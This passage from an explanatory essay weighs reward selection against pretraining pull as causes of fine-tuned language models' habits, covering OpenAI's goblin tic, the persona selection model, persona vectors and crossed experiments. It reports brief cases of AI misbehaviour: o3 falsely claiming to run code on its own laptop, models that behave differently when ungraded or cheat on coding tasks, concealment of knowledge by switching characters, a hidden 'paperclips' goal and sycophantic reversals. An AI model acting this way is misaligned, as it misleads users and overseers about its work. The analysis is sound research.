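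The next two findings are harder to explain that way. The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined. Over the course of training, mentions of these words also rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when those instructions were present.

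The similar proportions fit the account of shared weights. If training adds the same amount to a rare word's logit in every context, the word's probability rises by about the same factor everywhere. A rise from 1 to 5 percent in Nerdy answers would then accompany a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 percent elsewhere. Most people would notice only the first increase. OpenAI did not publish a test of this mechanism, but it also concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

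The habit also spread through supervised data. Reward favoured a playful style, and some of the playful answers contained goblins. As the word became more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs went into later SFT data. The next model could therefore learn the word without being rewarded for it. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, whereas most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

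OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the investigators found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the start of the instruction, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

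### What the goblin case leaves to pretraining

The reward is the best available explanation for why the metaphors became more common, but it does not explain where they came from. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The metaphors and their association with a nerdy voice must have come from the base model or some earlier fine-tuning.

NDTV Profit's *Ghost In The Code* suggests the connection came from the popular image of nerdy people as fans of *The Lord of the Rings* and *Dungeons & Dragons*. That fits goblins, trolls and ogres but not raccoons or pigeons. The full list looks more like small or unruly creatures that people use as comic insults, and a model could have learned to group them from ordinary writing. Neither suggestion comes with a test on the base model. Researchers could run one by giving the base model the Nerdy instructions and counting how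 often it mentions these creatures.

It is also unclear what the Nerdy reward favoured. OpenAI compared different answers to the same task, and the answers with goblins may also have been funnier or more playful. If the reward favoured playfulness, goblins became more common only by association, as apologies did in the example of restating the user's problem. To find out, an auditor could replace only the word "goblin" with "rascal" in finished answers and score them again. If the scores fell, the reward favoured the word itself.

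### Explaining any behaviour after the fact

A critic can object that reward selection is too easy to use as an explanation, because developers reward models for many things and almost any trait will have accompanied some rewarded answer. We could explain frequent apologies by supposing that raters liked humility, and rare apologies by supposing that they liked confidence. Since reward can account for either outcome, citing it does little to explain why one of them happened.

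An audit answers part of this objection because its result can contradict the proposed explanation. If the Nerdy reward had scored answers the same with or without creature words, or had given those words lower scores, that would have counted against OpenAI's explanation. The investigators also had a reason to look at the personality training before they found the reward, since they already knew that the words were concentrated in Nerdy answers.

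The 76.2 percent figure needs some caution because OpenAI does not say how many datasets or reward signals it checked. The smallest number of datasets that gives this figure is 21, with 16 showing the preference. If a reward had no preference and each dataset was equally likely to go either way, at least 16 of 21 would show the preference about 1.3 percent of the time. But an auditor who checked 20 such rewards would have nearly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one with a result that strong. The same percentage across more datasets would be much less likely to occur by chance. The rise during training also supports OpenAI's explanation, separately from the audit.

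Audits are also limited in practice to traits that someone has thought to measure. *The goblins are the paperclips* points out that this habit was easy to notice because it involved a single noun that a text search could find. A change in how often a model uses a tool, or in how it frames an ambiguous question, could spread in the same way without being noticed.

Predictions made before training would be a stronger test. The appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describe one that could count against the selection view. A researcher would first show that a pretrained model can recognise red, then design an RL procedure that rewards it for approaching red objects. The researcher would then predict that the model will approach purple objects instead, because that pattern is more natural to learn. If such predictions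 came true across many domains, reward would be a poor guide to what models learn.

OpenAI has not reported the matching experiment for goblins, which would compare two training runs that differ only in whether the Nerdy reward favours creatures. Its fixes changed the reward and the training data together, so even a sharp fall in goblin mentions in later models would not show how much each change contributed.

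### Predictions of the reward selection view

In the matching experiment, mentions of goblins should become more frequent only when the reward favours them or something correlated with them. If a different reward favoured railway metaphors, the same base model should come to use those more often, as long as it sometimes used them at the start. An auditor should also be able to predict many of the side effects by measuring which traits accompany high scores before and during a run.

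The same reward should make different base models behave more alike if each samples the rewarded behaviour often enough. With enough RL, this should apply even to behaviours that were very rare at first, such as chess moves that a model almost never chose before training. If developers later train the goblins away and then continue with data that neither favours nor discourages them, reward selection gives no reason to expect the goblins to return.

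The view also predicts that a rewarded habit will appear outside the situations where it earned reward, wherever the same computation is active. Cheating learned on programming tasks could spread this way. If *Physics of RL* is right about varied training, the models with the most varied RL training should be the most sensitive to evidence about how someone will grade them. A reward-seeking model may change what it does when it learns that nobody will grade the result, while a model with separate habits for each task should do much the same work.

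## The case that pretraining data decides what is kept

A base model can continue text by almost any kind of writer. Advocates of pretraining pull think that fine-tuning mostly determines which of those writers the model imitates, and that the model then adopts the writer's other habits, whether or not fine-tuning rewarded them.

### From simulators to personas

AI safety researchers used to sort future systems into agents that pursue a goal unprompted, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that language models are simulators instead, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts. A simulator can produce a character with goals without having those goals itself, much as the laws of physics govern people who have goals but have none themselves.

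Three months later, *Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior* (Jozdien, 2022) applied this picture to fine-tuning. OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning an earlier model on polite, uncontroversial text. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 often gave, with high confidence, evasive answers that hardly anyone would give. Jozdien proposed that the fine-tuning data had acted as evidence that the world to simulate was one where people hedge far more than they really do.

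The proposal also covered a kind of attractor, a pattern that returns after a disturbance. Here the pattern returns within a single text, while the weights stay fixed. After someone inserted "you are a murderer" into a wedding toast, the model's continuation soon became wholesome again. Jozdien argued that base models do much the same, because likely events tend to follow an unlikely one in any text, and that fine-tuning had strengthened the return by narrowing the range of likely worlds.

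In 2023 the LIMA paper by Zhou and colleagues stated a related claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", while fine-tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the later dispute to vague terms. Critics, including Lambert, took the hypothesis to imply that a little fine-tuning should be enough, and pointed to tasks where performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning. The paper proposes a more precise measure, the length of the program needed to get a given level of performance out of a model. Fine-tuned models need far shorter programs than their base models to reach the same strong performance.

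A claim only about formats now looks too weak. *Represented but misread* (2026) intervened on models' internal computations at different training stages. After fine-tuning, the models still represented the text they had to judge, but they drew on that representation differently when processing the question. The change involved early-layer weights and affected the quality of the judgement as well as its wording.

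### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues stated the current version of the view in February 2026, and they credit janus and several others with the general idea. A persona, in their sense, is a character that a model has learned from text to simulate. For example, when the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it had David write a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, so learning to predict such stories means learning to keep track of both.

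The persona selection model consists of four claims. Pretraining gives a language model a range of possible characters for the assistant in a dialogue, some more probable than others. Fine-tuning on an answer makes the characters who would give that answer more probable and the others less probable. Fine-tuning still leaves a range of characters, so the prompt can shift the probabilities further. The character's traits largely determine how the finished assistant behaves, so asking what the character would do is a good way to predict the assistant's behavior.

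The apologetic model illustrates this. Suppose that in 10 percent of transcripts the base model writes the assistant's lines as a service worker, who apologises in 30 percent of answers. In the other 90 percent it writes them as someone who apologises in only one answer in 90. The overall rate of apology is then 4 percent. Because an apology is 27 times as likely from the service worker, one apologetic training example raises the odds on the service worker from 1:9 to 3:1, and a second raises them to 81:1. After those two examples, an ideal Bayesian learner would apologise in almost 30 percent of its answers. It would also have the service worker's other habits, such as asking whether there is anything else it can help with, although no training example contained them.

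The rise from 4 to 30 percent matches the earlier example, where reward favoured restating the user's problem, so it is not evidence for one explanation over the other. But if the persona account is right, any text typical of a service worker should raise the rate of apology, even text with no apology or restatement.

The account also explains how training on one prompt can affect behavior on another, which the formulas for RL don't specify. If two prompts share a speaker, evidence about the speaker from one applies to the other, as it did with Alice and Bob. Marks and colleagues think pretraining has already created a vast number of such links.

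They accept that fine-tuning teaches the model some new things. For instance, no character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model has to learn during fine-tuning that the assistant knows it. They do not claim that the model always stays in character or plays the character well.

A stricter, related view holds that fine-tuning is only conditioning. On this view, each training example is evidence about the hidden context of a text, especially who is speaking, and the fine-tuned model is still a pure predictor of text with an updated estimate of that context. The strict view covers everything the model writes, whereas the persona selection model mainly covers the assistant's lines, so evidence against the strict view may not refute the persona selection model.

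### Habits that no reward plausibly favoured

If pretraining supplies the character, fine-tuned models should have human habits that were of no use in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5's phrase "our ancestors" is a mild example, and Marks and colleagues also cite stranger ones. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made a mistake while copying a number by hand. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Raters probably did not prefer false claims like these, but people often write such things about themselves.

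Some habits that models keep seem to hurt their performance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning appeared to get worse when it did. Any reward for good play would have worked against the panic, so its survival is better evidence for the influence of pretraining data than the survival of a habit that made no difference to reward.

Researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning and stopped just before it named a secret goal. The model completed the text with making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it "extremely implausible" that fine-tuning favoured this goal, and they report that assistants early in fine-tuning sometimes express it too. Because the opening had to be completed with a goal and the model supplied the most familiar one, the result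 is poor evidence that Claude has a hidden goal, but it is good evidence that the content came from pretraining data.

The goblin case is a reason for caution about the milder examples, because one of OpenAI's rewards favoured goblins even though OpenAI had not set out to reward them. Marks and colleagues say that they are "not aware" of a direct incentive for Claude to express emotions, but there could be an indirect one. The word-swapping audit suggested for goblins could show whether a reward favours a phrase such as "our ancestors". The paperclips are harder to explain by reward, since few training answers would have named a secret goal.

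### What base and fine-tuned models share inside

If fine-tuning selects a character that already exists, the model should also represent that character with parts it had before fine-tuning. Researchers often look for such parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", each active for only a few kinds of text. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its fine-tuned version too, which suggests that most features keep their meaning.

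Several features respond both to characters in stories and to the assistant's own situation. One in Claude Opus 4.5 is active when the model withholds information and in stories about people who hide their thoughts. One in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active in descriptions of panicking people and when the model is threatened with shutdown. Such features also affect behaviour. When researchers activated features for sycophancy or sarcasm in an earlier Claude model, the assistant became sycophantic or sarcastic.

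In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for when such representations form. They took saved checkpoints from the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and had the model at each checkpoint write as a character with some trait, such as harmfulness or humor, and as a character with the opposite trait. The difference between the model's average internal activity in the two cases is the trait's persona vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity while it writes something else should make the trait stronger.

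Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. These early vectors still strengthened the same traits in the final model, after SFT, preference training and RL. Their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score close to 0. The representation therefore kept changing substantially after it first appeared.

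Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and fine-tuning "only tunes its volume". Their experiment supports the claim about pretraining better than the claim about fine-tuning. It shows that adding an old direction still has its old effect, but a fine-tuned model might normally produce the trait in another way. The vectors for harmfulness and sycophancy lost strength mainly during preference training, which suggests that these traits come from pretraining but that preference training helps determine how often they appear.

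Fine-tuning also changes the strength of persona effects unevenly. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much a model's answers shift when it takes on a persona with a given attribute. The shifts generally kept their direction from base model to fine-tuned model, but their average size ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the base model's, depending on the model and training stage. In Olmo 3, SFT strengthened the shifts for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it reduced the differences linked to gender in all three tasks.

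The assistant character seems to have a forerunner in base models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three fine-tuned models answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role and for the models' ordinary answers. The assistant axis is the direction from the average across roles to the average for ordinary answers. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. One model in the role of an economist normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after a push it answered that it had been born in São Paulo.

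Lu and colleagues tested what the axis meant before fine-tuning by taking it from the fine-tuned versions of two models and applying it to base models from the same families. They had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to", 400 times at each strength. Towards the assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. They infer that the assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters and that the association with being an AI came later. They also found that the main dimensions separating the roles were nearly identical in one base model and its fine-tuned version. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the base model was processing answers that the fine-tuned one had generated.

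Emotions fit the same pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotional content from the activity of base models as accurately as from that of fine-tuned ones, although fine-tuning had rearranged how the models encoded it.

Marks and colleagues warn that all of this evidence may be lopsided. Features that come from pretraining may be easier to interpret, because researchers can see what activates them in an enormous amount of human text. A mechanism that arose during RL might match no familiar concept, in which case researchers would tend to overlook it. Marks and colleagues compare this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. The shared features show that fine-tuning reuses a lot, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it adds.

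### The coin that favours the assistant

Researchers can test a prediction of the strict view in text outside the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that announces a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the assistant must calculate the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, one of the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers. If it lands tails, the assistant must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of the tasks the model least prefers. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it.

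A pure predictor should treat the coin as fair, but Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The full test had 50 versions, covering every pairing of five preferred and five dispreferred tasks, each repeated with heads and tails swapped. The fine-tuned model consistently favoured the outcome that suited the assistant, while its base model typically stayed near 50 percent.

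Fine-tuning must therefore have produced the bias, and evidence about the assistant's character gives no reason to expect a coin flipped by the user to land in the assistant's favor. An advocate of conditioning could follow Jozdien in considering hypotheses about whole worlds, not just speakers, and suppose that the model now predicts a world where events go the assistant's way. But ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't seem to contain evidence for such a world.

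Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject whenever it has to continue a document that gives instructions for making anthrax, even when the document contains no dialogue. A pure predictor would sometimes continue the instructions. Some features also exist only in fine-tuned models. In one study, they made up less than 1 percent of features but often concerned refusals and responses to false information, so even this small share could affect behaviour a good deal.

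These results are evidence against the claim that fine-tuned models are still pure predictors. They do not show that these models resemble base models only when speaking as the assistant. When the chat formatting was removed, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were a line in a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might.

### What might lie behind the persona

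If the fine-tuned model is more than a predictor, something besides the assistant character could be influencing what it writes. At one end of the range of possibilities that Marks and colleagues describe, the model is like an operating system on which the character runs. It has no aims of its own, and any goals in the output belong to the character. On this view, the coin flip result must come from the assistant's traits spilling over into other speakers' lines.

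The "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, is at the other end. On this view, the model has its own goals, perhaps quite alien ones, and wears the assistant character as a mask only as long as that serves them. Fully understanding the character would not be enough to predict how such a model behaves.

An intermediate possibility is that fine-tuning adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character the model plays. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged could learn to try one character after another until the user stays, even though none of the characters cares about engagement. A model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The system as a whole would then be concealing what it knows, even though no character would be lying. In both examples, pretraining supplies the characters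 and reward selects the mechanism that switches between them, so explaining the model's behavior requires both.

*ANIMASK* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the model is neutral toward the characters it plays. It had six models play characters in simulated stories and compared their decisions with those the same models made without the character description. The models mostly did what the character called for, but largely because they would have done so anyway. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. At a point that called for force, she chose caution, and so did the model without her description. This default may itself be the assistant's character, so the finding fits the assistant's character leaking into the role as well as it fits a separate agent playing the role.

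RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas. Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go from RL alone, with no human games. Marks and colleagues have two reasons to expect language models to rely on personas instead. Fine-tuning may teach them little that is new, although the evidence on that is mixed. And a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can reuse that ability to pursue goals itself. Training probably adapts existing abilities before it builds new ones from nothing, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

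Both reasons could weaken as RL grows. A longer run gives new mechanisms more time to form and takes the model further from its base. Developers may also train models on work that no character in the pretraining data does, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. But each new pretraining corpus also contains more text about earlier AI assistants, which gives later models a better-defined character to adopt. Marks and colleagues say they do not know whether the account will hold. Fine-tuning grew substantially during 2025, and their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the account did not become noticeably less useful to them.

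Beliefs about the grader became more influential during o3's RL run, which might seem to count against the persona explanation. An advocate of personas could answer that human writing includes many students who write for the examiner, and that RL only selected that character.

### What the view rules out

Like reward selection, the persona account can explain almost any result after the fact, because human writing has so many characters that at least one would fit almost any behavior.

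Base rates make the problem worse. Suppose developers train a model to answer "I do not have a system prompt" when it does have one (instructions from whoever deploys the model). Suppose also that 1 in 100 of the characters it might play is dishonest, and that dishonest characters are ten times as likely as honest ones to give this answer. One such example raises the share of dishonest characters from 1 to about 9 percent. An advocate could cite the ninefold rise if the model later lied more, or the 91 percent of characters that are still honest if it did not.

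The view regains its content once researchers commit themselves in advance. They would first measure in the base model which traits go together in the same speaker, and then predict which traits will change, and in which direction, relative to the model before fine-tuning. Several outcomes would then be ruled out:

- Traits that the base model associates with the trained behaviour stay put, while traits that it associates with the opposite behaviour rise.
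- Two sets of answers imply very different speakers but have the same side effects. Training a model to say that it cannot disclose its system prompt, for example, makes it as dishonest elsewhere as training it to deny having one.
- The same examples have the same side effects in two base models that associate the behaviour with different kinds of people.
- A model pursues a stable goal across many settings in a way that resembles no person, fictional character or machine in its pretraining data.

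The strict view also rules out a biased coin, and there it has already failed.

Marks and colleagues attribute some very unhuman errors, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a model that is trying to play its character but lacks the skill. They compare the model to a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so writes a scientist who gets it wrong. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but defenders of the view could use it to explain away almost any failed prediction. If lack of skill is the cause, the errors should become rarer in more capable models, so odd behaviour that persists or grows with capability should count against the view.

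### What pretraining pull predicts

If this view is right, what a model keeps should depend on its pretraining data even when the rewards are identical. Two base models that learned different concepts of a helpful assistant should have different unrewarded habits after the same fine-tuning, and adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data should improve the fine-tuned assistant's behavior.

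Fine-tuning should also work much faster when it targets a character the model already has. If training were strict conditioning, a character that starts at a probability of one in a million would reach even odds after about 20 examples, if each were twice as likely from that character as from the others. Real training is less efficient, but a behaviour that belongs to no character the model already has should still take far more examples or far more RL, and should spread less to other situations.

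If this view is right, a model in a situation unlike any in training should do what its character would do. Telling a model with a conscientious character that nobody will grade the result should change its behavior little, but changing who seems to be speaking should change it a lot. Lu and colleagues saw something like this in simulated conversations, where models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code but drifted from it when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them on their own nature. Lu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "only loosely tethers" a model to its character.

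Under strict conditioning, whether a suppressed habit returns depends on which character the later training data favor. If developers train the apologies away and then continue with data that every character is equally likely to have written, there is no reason for the apologies to return, because such data don't favor any character over another. The apologies should return if the later data resemble a service worker's writing, even if that writing contains no apologies. If they returned after training on neutral data, there would have to be another explanation. Perhaps the curt training had suppressed the old character's behavior without making that character much less probable.

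## How experiments can tell the two explanations apart

Both explanations can usually account for the habits of a single fine-tuned model, as they did for the rise in apologies from 4 to 30 percent. Researchers therefore need comparisons in which only one possible cause changes.

### Six designs

| Design | What changes | What stays the same | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several base models, one reward | Pretraining | Reward, prompts, training settings | Whether pretraining affects the final behaviour |
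| One base model, several rewards | Reward | Base model, prompts, training settings | Whether reward affects the final behaviour |
| Crossed design | Both, in every combination | Training settings | The size of each effect, and whether one depends on the other |
| Random-reward control | Whether scores depend on the answers | Base model, prompts, algorithm | How much would change whatever the reward favoured |
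| Reward audit | One feature of a finished answer | The rest of the answer, the reward | Whether the reward favours that feature |
| Checkpoint series | The stage of training | The model's line of descent, the test prompts | When the behaviour appears or changes |

Varying pretraining is the most direct test of pretraining pull, but it is expensive to do well. Ideally, researchers would train two copies of the same network on texts that differ only in whether they include customer-service transcripts, then give both the same RL training. If apologies ended up common in one copy and rare in the other, the transcripts would be the cause. But most researchers have to use base models that companies have already released. These differ in size, architecture and vocabulary as well as data, so if they behave differently after the same fine-tuning, that shows only that something before fine-tuning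 matters.

Varying the reward on one base model takes less compute than pretraining several models. One run could reward apologies, another penalise them, and a third do neither. If the apology rates ended at 30, 1 and 4 percent respectively, the reward would clearly be responsible. If the rate also rose to 30 percent in the third run, something else about fine-tuning must have raised it, such as another rewarded trait or a new character.

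In a random-reward control, each answer gets a random score. No answer has an advantage on average, so in theory RL should not push the model steadily towards any behaviour. A real run can still change the model, because some answers in a finite sample score higher by luck and because some training algorithms treat common and rare answers differently. Suppose a behaviour rises from 20 to 50 percent with accurate rewards and to 40 percent with random ones. Only the last 10 points depend on what the reward favoured. The other 20 points are evidence against reward selection, but they do not show that pretraining data caused the rise, since the algorithm may have produced it. Experimenters need several runs to rule out chance as the cause.

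An audit of the reward requires no training. OpenAI did one when it compared the scores of answers with and without goblins. If answers with the behaviour score higher, the reward could have selected it, but an earlier stage might already have made it common. A series of checkpoints can show when the behaviour became common, but not which part of a training stage was responsible.

### A worked crossed example

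Suppose researchers fine-tune two base models, A and B, on each of two datasets, X and Y, and measure how often each of the four resulting models apologises.

| | After X | After Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 60% | 50% |
| Base model B | 30% | 20% |

Models fine-tuned from base model A apologise 30 points more often than those fine-tuned from B, whichever fine-tuning data the researchers used. Fine-tuning on X rather than Y raises the rate by 10 points with either base model. The pretraining effect is therefore 30 points and the fine-tuning effect is 10.

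Suppose instead that A apologises in only 20 percent of its answers after Y, while the other three rates stay the same. Choosing A over B then adds 30 points after X and nothing after Y. Choosing X over Y adds 40 points on A and 10 on B. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the size of one effect depends on the other factor. The average effects are 15 points for pretraining and 25 for fine-tuning, but a team that tested only X and a team that tested only Y would disagree about whether pretraining matters. The 60 percent rate requires both A and X, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

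Some interactions depend on the scale of measurement. Under the reweighting formula, a given reward advantage multiplies a behaviour's odds by the same factor whatever its prior probability. A factor of 4 raises the probability from 50 to 80 percent in one base model and from 1 to about 4 percent in another, so the effect differs between the models in percentage points but not as a ratio of odds. Changing the scale cannot remove the interaction in the apology example, because A and B differ after X and are identical after Y.

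The measured sizes of the two effects also depend on what the researchers chose to compare. An experiment with two very different base models and two similar fine-tuning data sets will make pretraining look powerful, and one with similar base models and opposite rewards will do the same for fine-tuning.

### Cognitive biases in cross-tuned models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a crossed design to study cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgement. One test measured anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The researchers asked a model how much it would allocate to some purpose, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74 percent. The bias score compares the two sets of answers and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

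They judged it too costly to train the same network on different texts, so they used two existing base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each on two sets of example instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, and ran every combination with three random seeds. This gave 12 models, which they scored on 32 biases.

Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The average distance between two models' sets of bias scores was 1.18 if they shared a base and 1.33 if they did not, a difference of 12 percent. It was 1.24 if they shared fine-tuning data and 1.28 if they did not, a difference of 4 percent. A silhouette score, which is near 1 for cleanly separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.10 for grouping by base model and 0.03 for grouping by fine-tuning data. The base model therefore had the larger effect, but even the groups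 based on it overlapped heavily. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

The base models did not show all these biases. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning, while the developers' own fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data sets, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models above zero. They propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. If so, the two stages interact, because pretraining sets the direction of the bias but the bias appears only after fine-tuning.

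The comparison probably favoured pretraining, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as data, whereas both treatments were forms of instruction tuning. The researchers also trained small additions to the weights instead of all the weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that a trial version of each model kept at least 85 percent of the original's improvement on a knowledge test, but biases might respond differently to these changes. The main experiment used only SFT, so it gives little evidence about how pretraining compares with reward.

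### Why chatbots "delve"

Chatbots use words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more often than people do. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so ChatGPT was probably not just reproducing their overall frequency in its pretraining data. However, OpenAI has not published that data, and a base model could associate a rare word with a particular kind of writer, which overall frequencies would not show.

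Comparing chatbots with people cannot show what causes the differences between them, as *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) acknowledges about its own measurements of chatbots' habit of correcting themselves for emphasis. The comparison must also include a base model. Since nobody outside OpenAI could examine ChatGPT's base model, Juzek and Ward used the base and chat versions of Llama 2. They measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. The chat version scored 0.89 on ChatGPT's abstracts and 1.05 on human ones, while the base version scored about 1.6 on both. This suggests that fine-tuning moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, but the measure covers every feature of that style, not just the 21 words.

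They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. This was in effect an audit of raters' preferences, and the result was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve", perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots.

In a larger follow-up with clearer results, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 biomedical abstracts. The fine-tuned version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, a rise of more than 8,000 percent. That percentage is unreliable because the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The rise in "underscore", from about 4 to 125 per million, is more reliable.

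The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair were on the same topic and of similar length, but one had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they kept 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4 percent of the time, a small preference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

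The small preference in this experiment explains why such words became more common better than it explains the size of the increase. In the standard reward model, a 52.4 percent win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1. Under the reweighting formula, that difference multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 2.6 at β = 0.1. An 84-fold increase, like the one for "nuanced", would require β to be about 0.02. β would have to be even smaller if the abstracts' other word differences accounted for part of the preference, as they probably did. In pairs where the word-rich abstract contained "nuanced", it won only 46.6 percent of the time. The raters who shaped Llama may have had stronger preferences.

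Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, but the fine-tuned Llama had also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Comparing only the first and last versions of the model cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

### Following a habit from stage to stage

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, used open checkpoints to separate the effects of the training stages. When told to pick a word, 105 chat models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 attempts. SFT raised the rate to 14 percent, then preference training lowered it to 7 percent and RL to 2 percent.

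Across 96 such questions, the share of Olmo's answers that matched the chat models' favourite rose from 23 to 54 percent at SFT and changed little afterwards. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer at all, because Parikh sampled the base model as a plain text predictor. To avoid this problem, he also had the model rank about six popular answers to each question. The base model already ranked the chat models' favourite first in 68 percent of the categories, compared with 17 percent by chance, and SFT did not raise that share. This supports pretraining pull, because the preference existed before fine-tuning made it visible.

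The same base model can change at different stages depending on the training recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that on one Olmo 3 route, SFT removed 45 to 80 percent of the base model's diversity, depending on the task, and preference training removed little. On another route, preference training removed a further 2 to 63 percent.

Open checkpoints may also show too little of a habit for researchers to trace how it develops. *Not X, but When* (2026) found between 2.4 and 8.7 uses of a Mandarin writing tic per 10,000 characters in commercial models. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints it examined had fewer than 0.5, about half the rate in human writing.

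For sycophancy, the answer can depend on the measurement. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied one form of sycophancy, in which a model abandons its answer under pressure from a user. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. In one question, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and had the user disagree. They then measured how much more often the model reversed its verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

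Most lines of models already yielded to pressure before fine-tuning. Between the base model and the final model, the increase in reversals under disagreement typically changed by 11 percentage points, up or down. But fine-tuning strongly affected which questions made a model yield. Hermes 3 and Meta's own chat model came from the same Llama base, yet on the cookie question, disagreement raised the chance of a reversal from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes 3 and from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's model.

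Huang and Cai then tried to predict each final model's pattern across 240 questions from its earlier checkpoints. Knowing how the base model responded to pressure removed at most 15 percent of the prediction error left after using its answers without pressure. Knowing how the model's own checkpoint after preference training responded removed 85 to 98 percent. In models trained with RL directly from the base, the base model was a much better predictor, removing 33 to 94 percent on a related measure.

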